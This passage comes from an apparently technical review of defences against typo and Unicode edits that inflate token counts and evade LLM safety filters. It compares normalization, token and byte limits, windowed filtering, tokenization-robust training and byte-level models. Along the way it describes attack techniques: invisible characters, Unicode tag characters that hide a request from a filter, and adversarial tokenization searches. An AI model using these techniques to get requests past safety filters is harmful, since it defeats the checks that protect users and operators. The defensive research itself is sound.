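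Invisible characters are even harder to catch this way because they also count as characters. If each takes one token, the adversary can slightly more than double the token count before the average number of characters per token falls below 2.69.

To find a disguised passage inside normal text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time, and they illustrate this with one mixed text and a five-token window. Their evidence that the filter works on very short texts comes from complete prompts, which differ from five tokens taken from the middle of a sentence. For example, "I do it, so" has 11 characters and normally takes five tokens, including the comma. Its 2.2 characters per token is below all four thresholds, so the filter would wrongly flag it. A 1,000-token text has 996 such windows, so even a small error rate per window would cause the filter to flag most long documents.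 Wider windows would reduce the false alarms but mix a short edited passage with more normal text, making it harder to detect.

### Cleaning the text first

A system can also undo some edits before it tokenizes the text. The edits that each cleanup step undoes depend on how Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines the characters involved.

| Edit | Cleaning step | Legitimate text at risk |
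|---|---|---|
| Accent stored separately from its letter | NFC normalization | very little |
| Bold, circled or full-width letters | NFKC normalization | superscripts, fractions |
| Zero-width spaces, soft hyphens | removal of invisible characters | Persian, Khmer, emoji |
| Cyrillic letters in a Latin word | replacement of look-alikes | units and formulas with Greek letters |
| Extra spaces | reduction to one space | indented code, tables |
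| Wrong, missing or swapped letters | spelling correction | names, code, quoted errors |

The mild form of Unicode normalization, NFC, joins an "e" and a separate accent into a single "é". The stronger form, NFKC, also replaces decorative variants with plain characters, so the bold "𝐨" becomes an ordinary "o" and the extra tokens from its four bytes disappear. But NFKC also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 2⁵, which is 32, becomes 25.

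Neither form changes Cyrillic look-alikes or removes zero-width spaces. Unicode publishes a list of characters that look alike, which a system can use to replace the Cyrillic "о" in "lоwer" with a Latin one. Replacing every look-alike would ruin Russian text, so it makes sense to replace letters only in words that mix alphabets. This rule misses "соре", an imitation of "cope" made entirely of Cyrillic letters, and it can damage "μm", the symbol for a micrometre, which combines a Greek letter with a Latin one.

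Removing invisible characters blocks the easiest way to add tokens without changing how a text looks, but some of these characters have a purpose. Persian spelling uses one inside words to stop letters from joining, Khmer uses zero-width spaces to show where a line may break, and another invisible character joins separate emoji into a single family emoji. A system can avoid most of the damage to such text by removing invisible characters only between Latin letters. Removing all accents does more harm. It turns the Turkish "ş" into "s", an edit that *TokSuite* uses to make questions harder for models.

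Only spelling correction fixes plain typos, and it can get them wrong because the intended text is not always clear. "Crd" could be "card", "cord" or an abbreviation. A corrector may also rewrite surnames and variable names, and it would change the misspelling in a question about whether "recieve" is correct. A simple corrector misses typos that make another real word, such as "cart" for "card", but these usually add no tokens.

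The safety filter and the chatbot should normally receive the same cleaned text. Unicode has invisible "tag" characters that mirror the Latin alphabet, and an attacker can write an entire request in them. If the system removes them only from the filter's copy, the filter will miss the request, but the chatbot may still read it. Spelling correction is a reasonable exception because it damages a lot of legitimate text. The system can run the filter on both the corrected and uncorrected versions, and pass only the uncorrected one to the chatbot.

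### Limits on length

A limit on characters doesn't prevent truncation, so the system should count tokens instead. It should count them after cleaning the text, because normalization can lengthen a text as well as shorten it. For example, NFKC expands one Arabic character, a religious phrase written as a single symbol, from 3 bytes to 33.

The count also has to come from the tokenizer of the model that will read the text. If a safety filter and a chatbot use different tokenizers, a text that fits in the chatbot's context window may not fit in the filter's, so the system needs a count for each.

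Tokenizing a very long text can itself overload a server. A limit in bytes prevents this and, if set high enough, doesn't reject any text that fits within the token limit. For example, if the longest token in the vocabulary has 128 bytes, a text of more than 256,000 bytes can't fit in 2,000 tokens, so the system can refuse it without tokenizing it.

The safest response to text over the limit is to refuse it and tell the user why. Silently cutting off the end is the worst response, because the missing part may contain the instructions or the harmful request. The system can also divide the text into overlapping windows and run the filter on each, so that a request on the border of one window falls inside the next.

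Dividing the text into windows reduces accuracy and takes more computation. With windows of 512 tokens that overlap by 128, a filter must run 261 times to check a document of 100,000 tokens. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it would flag 93% of harmless documents of this length. The developers would have to set a much higher threshold for flagging a window as harmful, or use a filter with a window as large as the chatbot's.

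Token limits also allow much less text in some languages than in others. With MiniCPM5-2B's tokenizer, a limit of 2,000 tokens allows about 9,200 characters of English but only about 700 of Khmer. A tokenizer that encodes Khmer in fewer tokens would fix this. Raising the limit for everyone would allow more Khmer text, but it would also let attackers use more tokens.

### Training on varied tokenizations

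Training can make a model's answers depend less on how the tokenizer splits words, though it can't reduce the number of tokens in a prompt. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tests this approach by fine-tuning models on text with randomly split tokens. It starts from StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two shorter ones.

StochasTok splits one token into two at each step, so it can't produce every possible tokenization. In the paper's example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution", but not "revol" or "volution", so StochasTok can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol", "ution". The researchers' own method, Uniform-K, draws with equal probability from all tokenizations of a text that are a set distance from the canonical one.

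They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". They then tested it on the normal tokenization and on randomly drawn ones. The number of splits is the average per original token during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
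| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The difference was larger against an adversary who searched for the most harmful tokenization of each question. The search changed the tokens a little at a time and kept the change that most favoured a wrong answer. It reduced the accuracy of the canonically trained model from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%. A further experiment suggests that Uniform-K's advantage comes from covering more of the possible splits, because making the splits equally likely without adding new ones brought no significant improvement.

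These attacks re-encode an unchanged string, which someone who can only send text can't do. The paper's evidence on edited text is much weaker. The researchers trained a tiny model of 50 million parameters from scratch, with and without random splits, and tested both versions on the *TokSuite* questions. Random splits lowered overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on neighbouring-key typos but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. The typo and contraction percentages are consistent with sets of 41 questions each, so the gain on typos would be only five more right answers.

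Training from scratch on random splits also made the tiny model worse at predicting normal text, with perplexity rising from 30 to 53. Fine-tuning avoids most of this problem because researchers can split the questions and keep the answers in normal tokens. Varied tokenization is therefore a promising addition to fine-tuning, but researchers still need to test whether it helps against typos by trying it on a larger model with edited text.

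### Training on typos

Another approach is adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. The usual method for text changes the words' embeddings rather than the words, shifting each number very slightly in the direction that increases the model's error.

Cohen and colleagues argue that training a model on small shifts in token embeddings can't prepare it for typos that split tokens. When "would" becomes "woudd", three rare tokens with quite different embeddings replace one familiar token, and all later tokens move two places along.

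They used 1,000 examples from BLESS, a test of how two words are related, to compare the method with a version that also trains on misspelled words. The table shows accuracy.

| Training | Unedited | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Shifted embeddings and typos | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

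Shifting the embeddings made almost no difference, and adding typos raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. Even then, deleting a letter lowered accuracy by 24 points. This loss is probably larger than it would be in normal text, because each question has only two words, so one typo damages half the question.

The paper contrasts this with word-level edits, which shifted embeddings handle well. In its tests on bank customers' questions, the method raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points when words were missing, replaced or out of order. But it also raised accuracy on unedited bank questions by 24 points and gave no such gain on BLESS, so it may have suited the bank questions better. The case against relying on shifted embeddings would be stronger if both kinds of edit had been tested on the same dataset.

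Tao and colleagues also tried training on noisy text. Without this training, replacing 10% of the characters changed a model's predictions by a divergence of 0.30. Training on text with either character noise or missing words reduced this to 0.17, so the model may have learned to cope with damaged text in general, without learning much about particular typos. A lower divergence means only that the predictions changed less, not that they were more accurate, since a model that ignored its input would have a divergence of 0.

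### Removing leftover tokens

*LiteToken* changes an existing model's tokenizer without retraining the model. It removes intermediate tokens like "sembly", "includ" and "tremend", which were so rare in training that the model may handle them poorly when a typo puts them in the input.

To find these tokens, the researchers ran tokenizers on a large collection of English web text. They looked for tokens that nearly always merge into a longer token and that have few different neighbours. The second condition excludes useful pieces such as "re", which can come before many endings. About 5% of the Latin-alphabet tokens in Qwen's vocabulary and 10% of those in Gemma 3's met both conditions.

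When the normal tokenizer outputs one of these tokens, LiteToken splits it and then merges the pieces again without using that token. For example, "Cor", "ruptions" becomes "corruption", "s", and "democr", "atically" becomes "democratic", "ally".

The researchers edited 10,000 questions so that each contained one of the removed tokens. The table shows the scores for the models' answers, where 100 is perfect. The scores on the unedited questions are the scores on the edited questions plus the reported losses.

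| Model | Unedited | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-3-8B with LiteToken | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3-32B with LiteToken | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

The smaller losses overstate LiteToken's benefit. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the loss from editing shrank by 0.69 points, but 0.51 of that came from a lower score on unedited questions. Scores on edited questions rose by 0.18 points, and by 0.50 with the smaller model. The test also favoured LiteToken, because every edit exposed a token that it removes.

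LiteToken doesn't reduce the token count either. On web sentences, the average rose 1.5%, from 171.2 tokens to 173.8. It removes some poorly trained tokens with little effort, but an adversary can still break words into the ones that remain.

### Reading bytes

A model that reads single bytes has no merges to break, and the one in *TokSuite* was among the least affected by edits.

This stability requires much more computation. At worst, typos can split a BPE model's input into single bytes, and a byte-level model reads every text that way. English takes about 4.4 times as many tokens as with Qwen3.8's tokenizer. For a standard transformer of width 4,096, that means about 5 times the computation for a prompt of 1,000 ordinary tokens and nearly 9 times for one of 10,000. Every user's prompts would need this extra computation to prevent attacks that may be rare.

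*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models also consistently struggle to match models with longer tokens, both in training efficiency and on later tasks. Researchers don't agree on which property of longer tokens is responsible. The paper tests this by adding the effects of longer tokens to byte-level training one at a time. If only some of these effects matter, a byte-level model might gain the benefits without a fixed vocabulary.

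### Learned segmentation

*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes some recent designs that read bytes but shorten the sequence inside the model. Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into "patches" of varying length, based on how hard the next byte is to predict. MrT5 drops the positions it no longer needs. The paper's own design keeps two versions of the text, one that gets shorter from stage to stage and one that preserves every byte.

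These designs recover much of the lost efficiency, but they may bring back a form of token inflation. If a model starts a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict, a typo is likely to trigger one. An adversary could then search for edits that create the most patches, just as they would search for edits that create the most tokens with BPE. The extra patches would increase computation in the main part of the model, though the total number of patches still couldn't exceed the number of bytes.

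The results from DNA also suggest caution, since DNAChunker's learned tokens were less stable than BPE tokens under single-letter changes. But developers can train learned segmentation to resist edits, which is a clear advantage over a fixed merge list. They could add typos to the training text and penalize the model whenever a typo creates extra patches.
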